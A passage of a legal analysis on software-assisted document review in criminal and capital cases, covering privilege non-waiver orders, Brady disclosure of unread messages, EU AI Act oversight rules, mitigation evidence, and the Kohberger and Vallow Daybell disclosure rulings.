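Handing over a privileged document can waive the privilege, meaning that the client loses the right to keep the document confidential. Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a federal court order that disclosure in a case it is hearing does not waive the privilege in that case or in any other federal or state case. Without such an order, Rule 502(b) protects a party only if the disclosure was accidental and the party took reasonable steps to prevent and correct it. The two sides might then argue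 about whether it was reasonable to let software assign the privilege label.

A court order can avoid that argument. It can provide for the return of documents "irrespective of the care taken", according to an official note quoted in McGuireWoods' *The Strange History of Rule 502 and Selective Waivers*. But Favro finds in *Addressing the Shifting Landscape for Rule 502(d) Non-Waiver Orders* that some courts have begun to insist that both sides agree to such an order, although the rule does not require it.

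These orders make it safer to let software label documents for privilege with less human checking. They may also help the side receiving the documents, because a lawyer who can get back a document produced by mistake has less reason to withhold every doubtful email. However, an opponent who has already read a privileged document will still know what it says.

Such an order would also do little for the accused's messages to his solicitor. It protects against waiver, but the police took those messages with his phone, so he mainly needs someone to stop the investigators from reading them.

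An opponent can test privilege labels more easily than relevance labels, because a civil party that withholds a document as privileged must normally describe it. Wilts (2026) reports in *Amazon privilege review in FTC case raises 'serious questions,' US judge says* that in July a federal judge ordered Amazon to produce several documents and allowed the FTC to seek a new privilege review.

### Favourable evidence that nobody has read

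Hartline and colleagues explain that to establish a Brady violation, a defendant must prove that the evidence was favourable, that the state suppressed it, and that the suppression caused prejudice. If a program labels the message "I never really saw his face" irrelevant and nobody on the prosecution side reads it, the message is clearly favourable, but the law is unsettled on whether the state has suppressed it.

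*Kyles v. Whitley* requires a prosecutor to learn of favourable evidence "known" to the police. The Supreme Court had no reason to consider whether this includes a message that the police possess but only a computer has processed. Later cases have not settled the question, because they mostly concerned information that somebody on the prosecution side knew about, or databases held by outsiders.

Hartline and colleagues think courts should treat the unread message as suppressed, because the duty to disclose evidence has grown steadily since 1963 and suppression does not have to be deliberate. They also draw support from rulings that accept prosecutors handing over huge files. In the appeal of Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, a federal court suggested in 2009 that a huge open file was unlikely to violate Brady unless the government acted in bad faith. Hartline and colleagues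 reason that if prosecutors comply because the defence has the document, they probably do not comply when the defence lacks it.

That inference is reasonable, but a court could instead read the Skilling decision as meaning that prosecutors need not search every file they hold, whether or not they hand the files over. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge this reading and argue against it, because it would excuse prosecutors for withholding evidence that the defence has no other way to get.

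The Skilling court also stressed that both sides had equal access to the file. That reasoning could weaken if prosecutors have much better software than defence lawyers do. A later court distinguished *United States v. Salyer*, a 2010 ruling that, unlike most, required prosecutors to identify favourable documents, partly because the defendants in the later case did not have a small legal team. On that view, a lone court-appointed lawyer has a better claim to a list of favourable documents than a company's large defence team does.

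The prosecution's best authority is *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988). The police had failed to preserve clothing that might have cleared the accused, and the Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. A court could treat an unread message as only potentially useful and apply the same test. The defence would then almost always lose, because an officer who relies on a program's label usually does so in good faith.

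Courts might instead weigh the effort of searching against the chance of finding something. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. took roughly that approach before *Kyles*, and courts could still use it for evidence that nobody knows about. Good software would then increase the prosecution's duty, because a second search for favourable evidence takes far less effort than having people read everything.

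Deciding what prosecutors must disclose is even harder when police have copied more data than their warrant lets them search. Judges sometimes attach search instructions to a warrant, and these may cover only incriminating evidence. Courts could decide that Brady applies to all of the excess data or none of it. Hartline and colleagues also describe an "encounter rule", under which prosecutors would disclose favourable documents that analysts came across while separating the files, but could not search for more.

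### What prosecutors have been told

The Justice Manual, the US Department of Justice's handbook, gives federal prosecutors little guidance on this. It says that someone should generally review all the evidence gathered in an investigation, including anything obtained in searches. Hartline and colleagues found no mention of technology-assisted review (TAR) in its discussion of discovery, even though the department uses Relativity's software. A prosecutor who lets a program reject 39,000 messages therefore cannot tell from the manual whether those messages count as reviewed.

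Other guidance has the same gap. In 2012 the department and defence lawyers published a protocol for electronic discovery in criminal cases, which requires an accessible format and a table of contents for large handovers but does not cover TAR. In 2015 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, told judges that both sides must be able to rely on review software in big cases, but its guide does not cover how that software might hide or reveal favourable evidence.

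Hartline and colleagues want courts to adopt strict liability, under which the prosecution would breach Brady by withholding favourable, material evidence in its control even if nobody knew or suspected it existed. They prefer this to detailed rules about software, which would soon be out of date. An office responsible for every document it misses has a reason to run a separate search for favourable evidence.

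Hartline and colleagues fear that a negligence standard would discourage the extra search. That may be too pessimistic, since a court could find it negligent not to run that search. But judges would then have to decide which settings and samples were reasonable, which is the kind of supervision the researchers hope to avoid.

Strict liability also takes effect only after someone finds the missing document and shows that it was material. Individual prosecutors are immune from lawsuits over Brady violations, so the usual penalty is a new trial, perhaps years later. That threat may have little effect on how a busy officer sets a cut-off.

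Combined with *Youngblood*, strict liability could discourage offices from keeping data. An office would be responsible for every favourable message among the rejected ones it kept, but might not be responsible for any it had deleted in good faith. Courts that adopted strict liability would therefore need to require prosecutors to keep the rejected messages and the instructions and settings that led to their rejection.

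### Asking the accused to show what is missing

Suppose the stabbing happens in an American city, and the prosecution discloses 300 of the 40,000 messages on the eyewitness's phone. The defence lawyer asks for the elusion rate, and the judge follows *Schulte* and asks her to show a specific deficiency.

A defense lawyer can sometimes detect that the prosecution has not disclosed a message. An eyewitness's friend may have kept a copy, or a disclosed reply such as "honestly no idea" may appear without the question it answers. ComplexDiscovery suggests that civil litigants use similar methods, such as comparing what they receive with other sources and looking for missing people and conversations. But if the police have the only copy of a message that nobody answered, the lawyer has nothing to compare, and she would need the message itself to prove that the prosecution should have disclosed it.

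The reasons for the *Schulte* rule are also weaker in a criminal case. In a commercial dispute, discovery on discovery is usually a distraction, but a prosecutor must disclose favourable, material evidence to the accused whether or not anyone asks. How well the search worked bears directly on whether the prosecutor has met that duty. Cost is also a weak objection, because an office that has tested its software already has the elusion rate. The judge should also know if the office has run no test.

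Prosecutors have a better objection to sharing the rejected documents themselves. Under the Jencks Act, a federal law, they need not hand over a prosecution witness's earlier statements until the witness has testified on direct examination. Hartline and colleagues note that prosecutors may therefore refuse to let the defence read a sample. They add that separating out the favourable material matters most in these cases, because Brady evidence must reach the defence in time to use it.

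The Jencks Act does not justify withholding the figures. The size of the rejected set, the cut-off, the number of documents sampled and the number of mistakes found do not reveal any witness's words. The instructions are more sensitive because they may expose the prosecution's theory of the case, but a judge could read them privately.

For the documents, a court could adapt Hixson's order by having a lawyer independent of the prosecution read 300 rejected messages with the defence case in mind. Taking them from the hours after the stabbing would be better than sampling at random from the whole phone. Hixson's reasoning suggests ordering this when a program finds no favourable messages on the phone of an eyewitness whose identification is in dispute, because without data nobody can tell whether the software worked perfectly or failed badly.

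Prosecutors could fairly reply that every defendant will ask and trials will take longer. A standard statement in every case would avoid most of those arguments, and the disclosure terms in the Cerebras protocol would be a good starting point. Since 2020, Rule 5(f) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has required federal judges to issue an order about Brady compliance in each case, and they can punish prosecutors who disobey it. A judge could add a few lines to that order requiring the prosecution to describe its software and tests.

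### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates certain "high-risk" systems whether or not an opponent complains. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this work to people with necessary competence, training and authority.

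These rules do not require a person to check every label. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify individuals from biometric data, and it allows exceptions even for those. An office could probably satisfy Article 14 by checking samples, if the reviewers understood the software and had the power to reject its results.

It is doubtful whether the Act treats document labelling as high-risk. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, does not mention it by name. One entry covers systems that police or prosecutors use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. Labelling a message "relevant" does not obviously involve such an evaluation, although a "favourable" label may depend on whether the message undermines a witness. Another entry covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. Software that picks out the important documents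 in a case file would fit this description better if a judge used it than if a disclosure officer did.

A use listed in Annex III can still be exempt from the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment, unless they profile individuals. A supplier of review software would surely cite the Act's introductory text, which lists sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of a narrow task. But deciding which messages a prosecutor will never see is very different from sorting post for a clerk, because a wrong "not relevant" label can change the outcome of a trial. The exemption should therefore not cover a program whose rejections nobody checks.

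The EU has postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027. These duties will have little direct effect on capital trials, since no member state has the death penalty. Article 14 gives the accused no right to see an elusion rate or a sample of rejected documents, so defence lawyers would have to look for that right in national law.

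## What changes when the penalty is death

In an American capital trial, the jury first decides whether the accused is guilty. If it convicts him, it usually hears more evidence and then chooses between death and imprisonment. At this sentencing stage, prosecutors present aggravating evidence, such as the cruelty of the killing, and the defence presents mitigating evidence. Anyone labelling documents before the trial has to consider the sentence as well as the verdict, because a document that has nothing to do with the killing may still give a juror a reason to vote for imprisonment.

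### What the Supreme Court requires

In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made death automatic for first-degree murder. The plurality reasoned that execution is "qualitatively different" from any prison term, so the decision to impose it on a particular person must be more reliable. Two years later, in *Lockett v. Ohio*, the Court rejected a law that let the judge consider only a few mitigating factors. The defence may now offer anything about the accused's character, his record or the offence as a reason to spare him.

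Lawyers can cite *Woodson* when they ask for a more careful review, but the case concerned sentencing and did not decide how many documents a person must read. *Lockett* poses a harder problem for software because the Court refused to let a state limit mitigation to a list. Nobody can therefore write a complete list of what counts as mitigation, whereas civil litigants can define "responsive" in writing.

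Prosecutors can violate the Brady rule even if the only evidence they withhold is mitigation evidence. In *Cone v. Bell* (2009), Tennessee prosecutors told a jury that Gary Cone, a Vietnam veteran, was not a drug addict, while withholding police notes and witness statements that suggested he was. The Supreme Court thought this material would not have changed the verdict but might have changed the sentence. It told a lower court to decide whether there was a reasonable probability that the material would have changed at least one juror's view of the sentence.

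Taylor, Massoth and colleagues (2025), in *Defendant's Motion to Preclude the Death Penalty and Adopt Other Necessary Procedures*, read *Cone* as lowering the standard for a Brady violation at sentencing. They were defending Bryan Kohberger, whom Idaho had charged with murdering four students. Their reading goes further than the ruling, which kept the "reasonable probability" test. Still, more documents can matter at sentencing because it takes much less to sway one juror than to overturn a verdict.

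### Investigating a whole life

The American Bar Association, the main national body for lawyers, issued guidelines in 2003 for defending people who face execution. The defence team should include at least two lawyers, an investigator and a mitigation specialist, who gathers the client's life history. This history covers family, schooling, health, work and time in prison, and often starts with the lives of the client's parents. Taylor and colleagues stress that the guidelines also require the lawyers to independently investigate all the evidence that appears to incriminate their client.

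The Supreme Court consults the guidelines, though they are not law, when judging what reasonable lawyers do. In *Rompilla v. Beard* (2005), it held that defence lawyers had failed their client by not reading the court file on his earlier conviction, even though they knew the prosecution would use that conviction to argue for death. The file contained signs of mental illness and a harsh childhood. A reviewer looking only for proof of the earlier crime would have had little reason to select those pages.

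The Court added that lawyers need not "scour the globe" in case something turns up. They may stop when they have good reason to think further searching would be a waste. A defence lawyer could try to use this rule to justify not reading the documents a program rejected, but would need better evidence than the program's labels.

### A nurse's note in a school file

Suppose the stabbing happened in a state with the death penalty, and the defence obtains 900 scanned pages from the schools the accused attended. One page is a nurse's note from when he was nine: "Fell off bike again. Sleepy. Back to class 11.15."

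A program told to find documents about the stabbing would reject the note. A program running a separate search for favourable evidence would also reject it if its instructions covered only identification, self-defence and other suspects. A human first-pass reviewer with the same instructions would probably reject it too. The table shows how a mitigation specialist might interpret this note and three other invented entries.

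| Entry in the school file | Likely label under instructions about the stabbing | What a mitigation specialist might do |
|---|---|---|
| Age 9: "Fell off bike again. Sleepy." | Not relevant | Look for a head injury, and ask whether he really fell |
| Age 10: absent for 31 days in one term | Not relevant | Ask relatives where he was living |
| Age 11: "Used to read well. Now won't try." | Not relevant | Compare his schoolwork before and after the fall |
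| Age 14: "Hit another boy. No remorse." | Helpful to the prosecution | Ask a doctor whether a brain injury could explain it |

The nurse's note becomes valuable only when someone connects it with other evidence. If a hospital record from the same week shows a fractured skull, the note supports a claim of brain damage. If the defendant's aunt says he never owned a bike, the note may point to abuse. A program that labels each page separately cannot make either connection. One that reads the whole file might link the note to his later schoolwork, but it cannot use what the aunt knows until somebody interviews her.

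Better instructions would only partly help. Taylor and colleagues' examples of mitigation include childhood trauma, isolation, blows to the head, depression, devotion to family and excelling at school. A program given that list might score the nurse's note as borderline. But good schoolwork can count as mitigation, and so can the injuries and neglect that lead to bad schoolwork, so almost any page could qualify. With instructions broad enough to be consistent with *Lockett*, the program would select most of the file and save little reading, while with narrower ones it would miss evidence that nobody had anticipated.

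Sampling has the same weakness. A lawyer who draws the nurse's note from the rejected set before anyone interviews the aunt may well agree that it is irrelevant. The elusion rate (the share of rejected documents that are relevant) then looks misleadingly low, because the lawyer and the program lack the same information. The team would have to reread the sample after each important interview.

People should read a file this small in full, since 900 pages take 15 hours at a minute a page. Software can still help by listing every date, injury and change of address, as long as nobody treats an empty list as proof that there is nothing to find.

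### Sixty-eight terabytes in Idaho

The material in a capital case can be far larger than a school file. The *Gendron Trial Delay Motion*, from the federal case over the 2022 shooting at a Buffalo supermarket, describes more than four terabytes of digital material relevant to both guilt and punishment. Kohberger's lawyers put the total in his case at more than 68 terabytes.

The evidence included data from 67 electronic devices, more than 23,000 video clips from homes and businesses, and over 45,000 tips from the public. The defence had three lawyers, three investigators and a mitigation specialist. An expert told them that reviewing the devices and related data alone would take more than three years. In February 2025 the defence asked Judge Steven Hippler to rule out the death penalty, arguing that the prosecution had buried useful evidence in a disorganised mass of material and disclosed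 some of it late.

Taylor, Massoth and colleagues' *Reply to State's Response to Defendant's Motion to Preclude the Death Penalty* (2025) raised the estimate to hundreds of reviewers working for several years. They based it on a 2019 article by the law professor Jenia Turner, which estimates that one terabyte of text holds 75 million pages, or 18.75 million four-page documents. At 50 documents an hour, reading them would take 375,000 hours. Reading 68 terabytes would take 25.5 million hours, or a year's work for 12,750 people.

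But the reply also cites an estimate that a terabyte holds about 1,000 hours of video. If all 68 terabytes were video, watching everything once would take 68,000 hours, or a year's work for 34 people. The two results differ by a factor of 375, so a total in terabytes is a poor predictor of review time. Copies of phones and computers also contain many system files that nobody would read.

The devices and the video were the main difficulty, while the ordinary paperwork was manageable. Thompson and Jennings (2025), in *State's Response to Defendant's Motion to Preclude the Death Penalty*, count 15,914 numbered pages of reports and other documents, which one person working full-time could read in under seven weeks at a minute a page.

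### The prosecution's answer and the ruling

The prosecutors, Thompson and Jennings, replied that they had passed material on in the form they received it. The defence had received over 50 terabytes by about April 2023, more than two years before the trial date. The prosecutors had also supplied about 320 pages of what they called indexes and a searchable list of the FBI's material. Taylor and colleagues objected that the indexes described nearly 1,000 recordings only as "audio/video files", and that the defence could not search across documents or remove the passwords from PDFs.

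The prosecutors said they had asked what the defence would be, so they could look for evidence that supported it, and had received no answer. They believed they were "in no better position to identify potentially exculpatory evidence than the Defendant." That is plausible for mitigation, because the defendant's lawyers knew far more about his life. It is less convincing for a general search of the files if, as the defence argued, the prosecution's case software could search everything at once and tag every document about a person.

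The defence also alleged that the state had used expensive AI programs to help with the review. But in their reply, Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how much access the prosecutors and police had to such software. The allegation is therefore not evidence that a program labelled documents in a capital case, let alone that it labelled them badly.

FOX 13 Seattle's *What went Bryan Kohberger's way and what didn't at evidence motions hearing* reports that Hippler said at an April 2025 hearing that he expected most of the data to be surveillance video that nobody needed to go through. He also said he would probably make the prosecution certify that it had disclosed all the potentially favourable evidence it knew of. That certification would not cover a message nobody had read.

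On 29 April, Judge Hippler refused to remove the death penalty. He found neither a disclosure violation nor bad faith, Fixler reports in *Judge rules against defense's latest effort to drop death penalty*. "Defendant asked for 'everything,' and 'everything' is what he received," the judge wrote. He did not think prosecutors had to point out which records were relevant to the defence, although 92.9 ZZU reports that he accepted their duty to identify exculpatory evidence. He also noted that the defence had been receiving material the same way for over two years, according to The Independent's *Idaho judge denies Bryan Kohberger's 'hollow' attempt to strike death penalty* (2025).

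The most useful part of the order for other lawyers concerns the help that the defence could have requested. Fox News quotes Hippler as saying that the defence "has not sought additional resources" to hire people for the review. Daily Fly's *Judge Rejects Another Effort to Remove Death Penalty in Bryan Kohberger Case* (2025) reports that he also noted it had not requested additional tools. A claim that seven people cannot do the work is much weaker if nobody has asked the court for more staff or review software.

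The defence next asked for more time, which Hippler refused on 26 June, according to The Argonaut's *Kohberger trial will continue, judge says* (2025). KIRO 7 reports that he criticised the lawyers for not identifying what they had been unable to review or how they had sought help. His criticism resembles the demand for a "specific deficiency" in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, but it was fairer because the defence had the data, and a lawyer can list unopened phones without knowing what is on them.

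The prosecution called most of the data "completely irrelevant", and its experts had found nothing on the devices connecting Kohberger with the victims. That description should still worry anyone who relies on the prosecution's labels, because the absence of any connection could help the defence even if it makes a device irrelevant to proving guilt. Taylor and colleagues also expected Kohberger's own devices to be central to the account of his life they would give at sentencing.

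In July 2025 Kohberger pleaded guilty under an agreement that spared him the death penalty, so no jury had to weigh any of this. Hippler sentenced him to life in prison without parole, and Ada County District Court's *Current Case Summary* records the case as closed on 23 July. The plea leaves open whether the unread material contained anything that would have helped him.

### Why Vallow Daybell avoided a death sentence

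Kohberger's lawyers relied on an Idaho ruling from March 2023. Judge Steven Boyce had removed the death penalty from the case of Lori Vallow Daybell, who was later convicted of murdering two of her children, because prosecutors had disclosed evidence after the deadline. East Idaho News' *Bryan Kohberger defense looks to Daybell ruling in Idaho* reports that Boyce called the disclosure "inexcusably" late.

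The two sides in Kohberger's case described the late material differently. Taylor and colleagues mentioned about 5,000 pages and 30 hours of audio, while Thompson and Jennings counted more than 100 hours of audio and video, including recorded jail calls and visits. Some of the material arrived two weeks before jury selection. Just playing 100 hours of recordings would take one person two and a half 40-hour weeks.

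The defence's mitigation specialist, Mary Goody, said in a declaration that, besides listening, the team had to work out whether each item bore on the facts, on mitigation or on both. That left no time to investigate what they found.

Boyce did not find that the prosecutors had acted wilfully. He would ordinarily have postponed the trial, but Vallow Daybell had insisted on her right to a speedy one. He thought excluding evidence would be unfair to the state and dismissing the case would be too severe, so he removed the death penalty.

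Her husband, Chad Daybell, faced charges over the same killings but got a postponement, partly to review additional material. In the *Chad Daybell death penalty memorandum*, the court explained that his wife's refusal to delay her trial was a central reason for its ruling in her case. The death penalty remained available in his case, and a jury sentenced him to death in 2024.

| | Vallow Daybell | Kohberger |
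|---|---|---|
| Total material | More than 4 terabytes | More than 68 terabytes |
| Main complaint | Late disclosure | Volume, poor organisation and late disclosure |
| Time between the ruling and jury selection | Six days | About three months |
| Right to a speedy trial | She insisted on it | He had waived it |
| Death penalty | Removed | Kept |

Neither ruling concerned AI labels, but both suggest that judges in capital cases will ask whether the defence had a fair chance to review the material, and will not assume that someone must read all of it. One defence team had seventeen times as much data as the other, but it lost because it had more time and could not show what it had tried.

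An older case cited by Taylor and colleagues, *State v. Bellamy* (2011), is closer to the problem of software hiding a document from the prosecutor. A North Carolina judge declared a mistrial and barred the death penalty because the defence had not received all of an investigator's notes. The prosecutors had not known about the missing notes, but the state's investigator had written them and knew what they said. If only a program has processed a message, there may be no one on the state's side who knows what it says.

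### Do defence lawyers have a duty to use AI?

Hippler's criticism raises the question of whether a defence lawyer should have to ask for software. In *Parity in Practice*, a white paper for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, Clark (2026) argues that defence lawyers have an ethical duty to use AI and that ignoring it could amount to incompetent representation. He fears that prosecutors will get through a phone's messages in hours while the defence needs weeks and overlooks something critical.

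Clark's detailed argument supports a narrower duty for lawyers to learn what tools exist, how prosecutors use them, when to object and whether similar tools would help their own clients. He bases this on the American Bar Association's model rules on competence and diligence, which do not mention AI. He also warns against using as much AI as possible, and wants lawyers to decide which tasks suit it. On that view, a capital lawyer could reasonably use software on 67 devices but not on a school file.

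Clark wants a "lawyer-in-the-loop", who checks the factual and legal claims in an AI draft and takes responsibility for the final version. This is a good safeguard for a sentencing memorandum, because the lawyer can check the medical records for a diagnosis the program may have invented. But it has the same weakness as a human veto, because if the program leaves out the nurse's note, the draft contains no claim to check.

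He recognises that programs for classifying documents may miss relevant material, and he expects defence lawyers to understand their error rates. He also suggests asking prosecutors questions such as which tool they used, how they trained their staff, how often the tool makes mistakes and whether people verified the results. In a capital case, the defence should also ask whether anyone tested the tool on mitigation evidence, since good results on relevance would be a poor guide to how well it finds such evidence.

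Clark's examples are encouraging but anecdotal. The California Innocence Project used CoCounsel, a legal AI assistant, to look for inconsistent witness statements. A Wisconsin defence lawyer used JusticeText, a transcription program, to help uncover that detectives had destroyed evidence. Both tools helped lawyers find something, but we cannot tell from these successes how much the tools missed.

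Cost is a serious obstacle to the duty. Clark accepts that the ethical rules "may demand what defenders cannot deliver" if competence requires technology that a public defender cannot afford. Lawyers also need a system that keeps client information confidential, and Clark advises them to keep privileged documents out of AI systems when in doubt. A court's protective order may forbid uploading the prosecution's material.

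Some defence lawyers distrust products designed mainly for prosecutors and worry that using one will make it harder to challenge the prosecution's use of it. Also, if both sides run the same program with similar instructions, they are likely to miss many of the same documents, which makes the defence's search a poor check on the prosecution's.

### Whether higher stakes always call for more reading

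The simplest argument for human review in capital cases is that people should read everything because a missed document could lead to someone's death. The argument is right that more serious mistakes justify spending more hours to avoid them. A lawyer whose client faces execution should keep reading even when only one document in every 200 is relevant, a rate at which a company may sensibly stop.

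Critics can reply that a duty to read everything leads to cruder shortcuts when a team doesn't have the time. The team may skim, search for a few obvious words, or stop partway through when the trial starts. Blair and Maron's experiment showed that such searches can miss many relevant documents without the lawyers noticing.

An invented example shows when this reply works. Taylor and colleagues say a single phone often produces more than 10,000 pages, so suppose 67 devices produce 670,000. The defence team has 4,000 hours for reading, enough for 240,000 pages at a minute each. Software can select 67,000 pages that contain 80% of the useful evidence, or only 30% when the evidence is as hard to define as mitigation. Assume also that useful pages are evenly spread and that readers recognise each one they see.

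| How the team uses its time | Useful evidence found if software finds 80% | Useful evidence found if software finds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Read in order until the hours run out, without software | 36% | 36% |
| Read only what the software selected | 80% | 30% |
| Read the selection, then as much of the rest as possible | 86% | 50% |

Using software first and spending all 4,000 hours gives the best result in both columns. The team needs about 1,117 hours for the selected pages, which leaves enough time to read 29% of the rejected pages. But when the software is poor, a team that stops after the selected pages does worse than one that used no software. The case for software therefore depends on the team using the hours it saves to read rejected pages.

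The team can do better still by choosing what to review in those hours. School, medical and social work records may be a tiny share of the collection but contain much of the mitigating evidence. If they came to 6,000 pages, people could read them all in 100 hours. They could then read messages between the accused and his family, and leave car-park video until someone has a reason to watch it.

Whether the full duty is impossible depends on the case. Reading all 670,000 pages would take about 11,200 hours, or a year's work for six people. A state that wants to execute someone could pay for that, and a judge could allow the time. The millions of hours in Turner's estimate for text may not be feasible. Before accepting that a full reading is impossible, a court should find out how much of the data is pages, how much is video and how much no person could usefully read.

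More reading also delays the trial for the accused, who may be in prison while they wait. Kohberger's lawyers argued in March 2025 that a postponement would be unfair because he was being held without bail, although by June they wanted one. Extra hours don't help much if the reviewers don't know what to look for. For example, ten reviewers with instructions about the stabbing could all pass over the nurse's note.

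### Different checks for prosecution and defence

When only the prosecution has a document, a wrong "not relevant" label can keep it from the defence permanently. Idaho's Criminal Rule 16(a) requires prosecutors to disclose anything that tends to reduce the punishment, but they have to recognise it without knowing the accused's life story. The defence may not want to reveal its mitigation plans, because prosecutors could prepare a reply, and early in the case it may not have any.

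Prosecutors should therefore not let software decide which of the accused's own records might be mitigating. It is safer to hand over his phone data, school file and medical records in full. They cannot always do that with other people's phones, which contain private material, so someone trained in mitigation should check what the software rejected from those phones.

Handing over everything is fair only if the defence can use it. Taylor and colleagues note that in the Skilling case the government supplied a searchable file, a list of "hot documents" and several databases. Prosecutors who have already used software could add its transcripts, scores and tags with little extra work. They may object that some tags reveal their strategy, but a transcript hardly does. The defence should treat any labels it receives as a starting point, because whoever chose them may have been thinking only about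 proving guilt.

A defence team can rely on software more freely because the team keeps every document it received. If a low score puts a nurse's note near the end of the queue, the team can still go back to it after talking to a relative. If the system is confidential, the lawyers can also give the program information that they would never share with the prosecution.

Nobody outside the defence is likely to catch its mistakes before the sentence. The prosecution has no reason to look for mitigating evidence that the defence overlooked in its own files, and the accused may not remember a childhood fall or may not want to talk about his father. After a death sentence, new lawyers often argue that the trial lawyers did not investigate enough. They will need to know which documents people read, which ones the software rejected and what instructions it followed. With those records, they can run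 the search again using what relatives have since told them.
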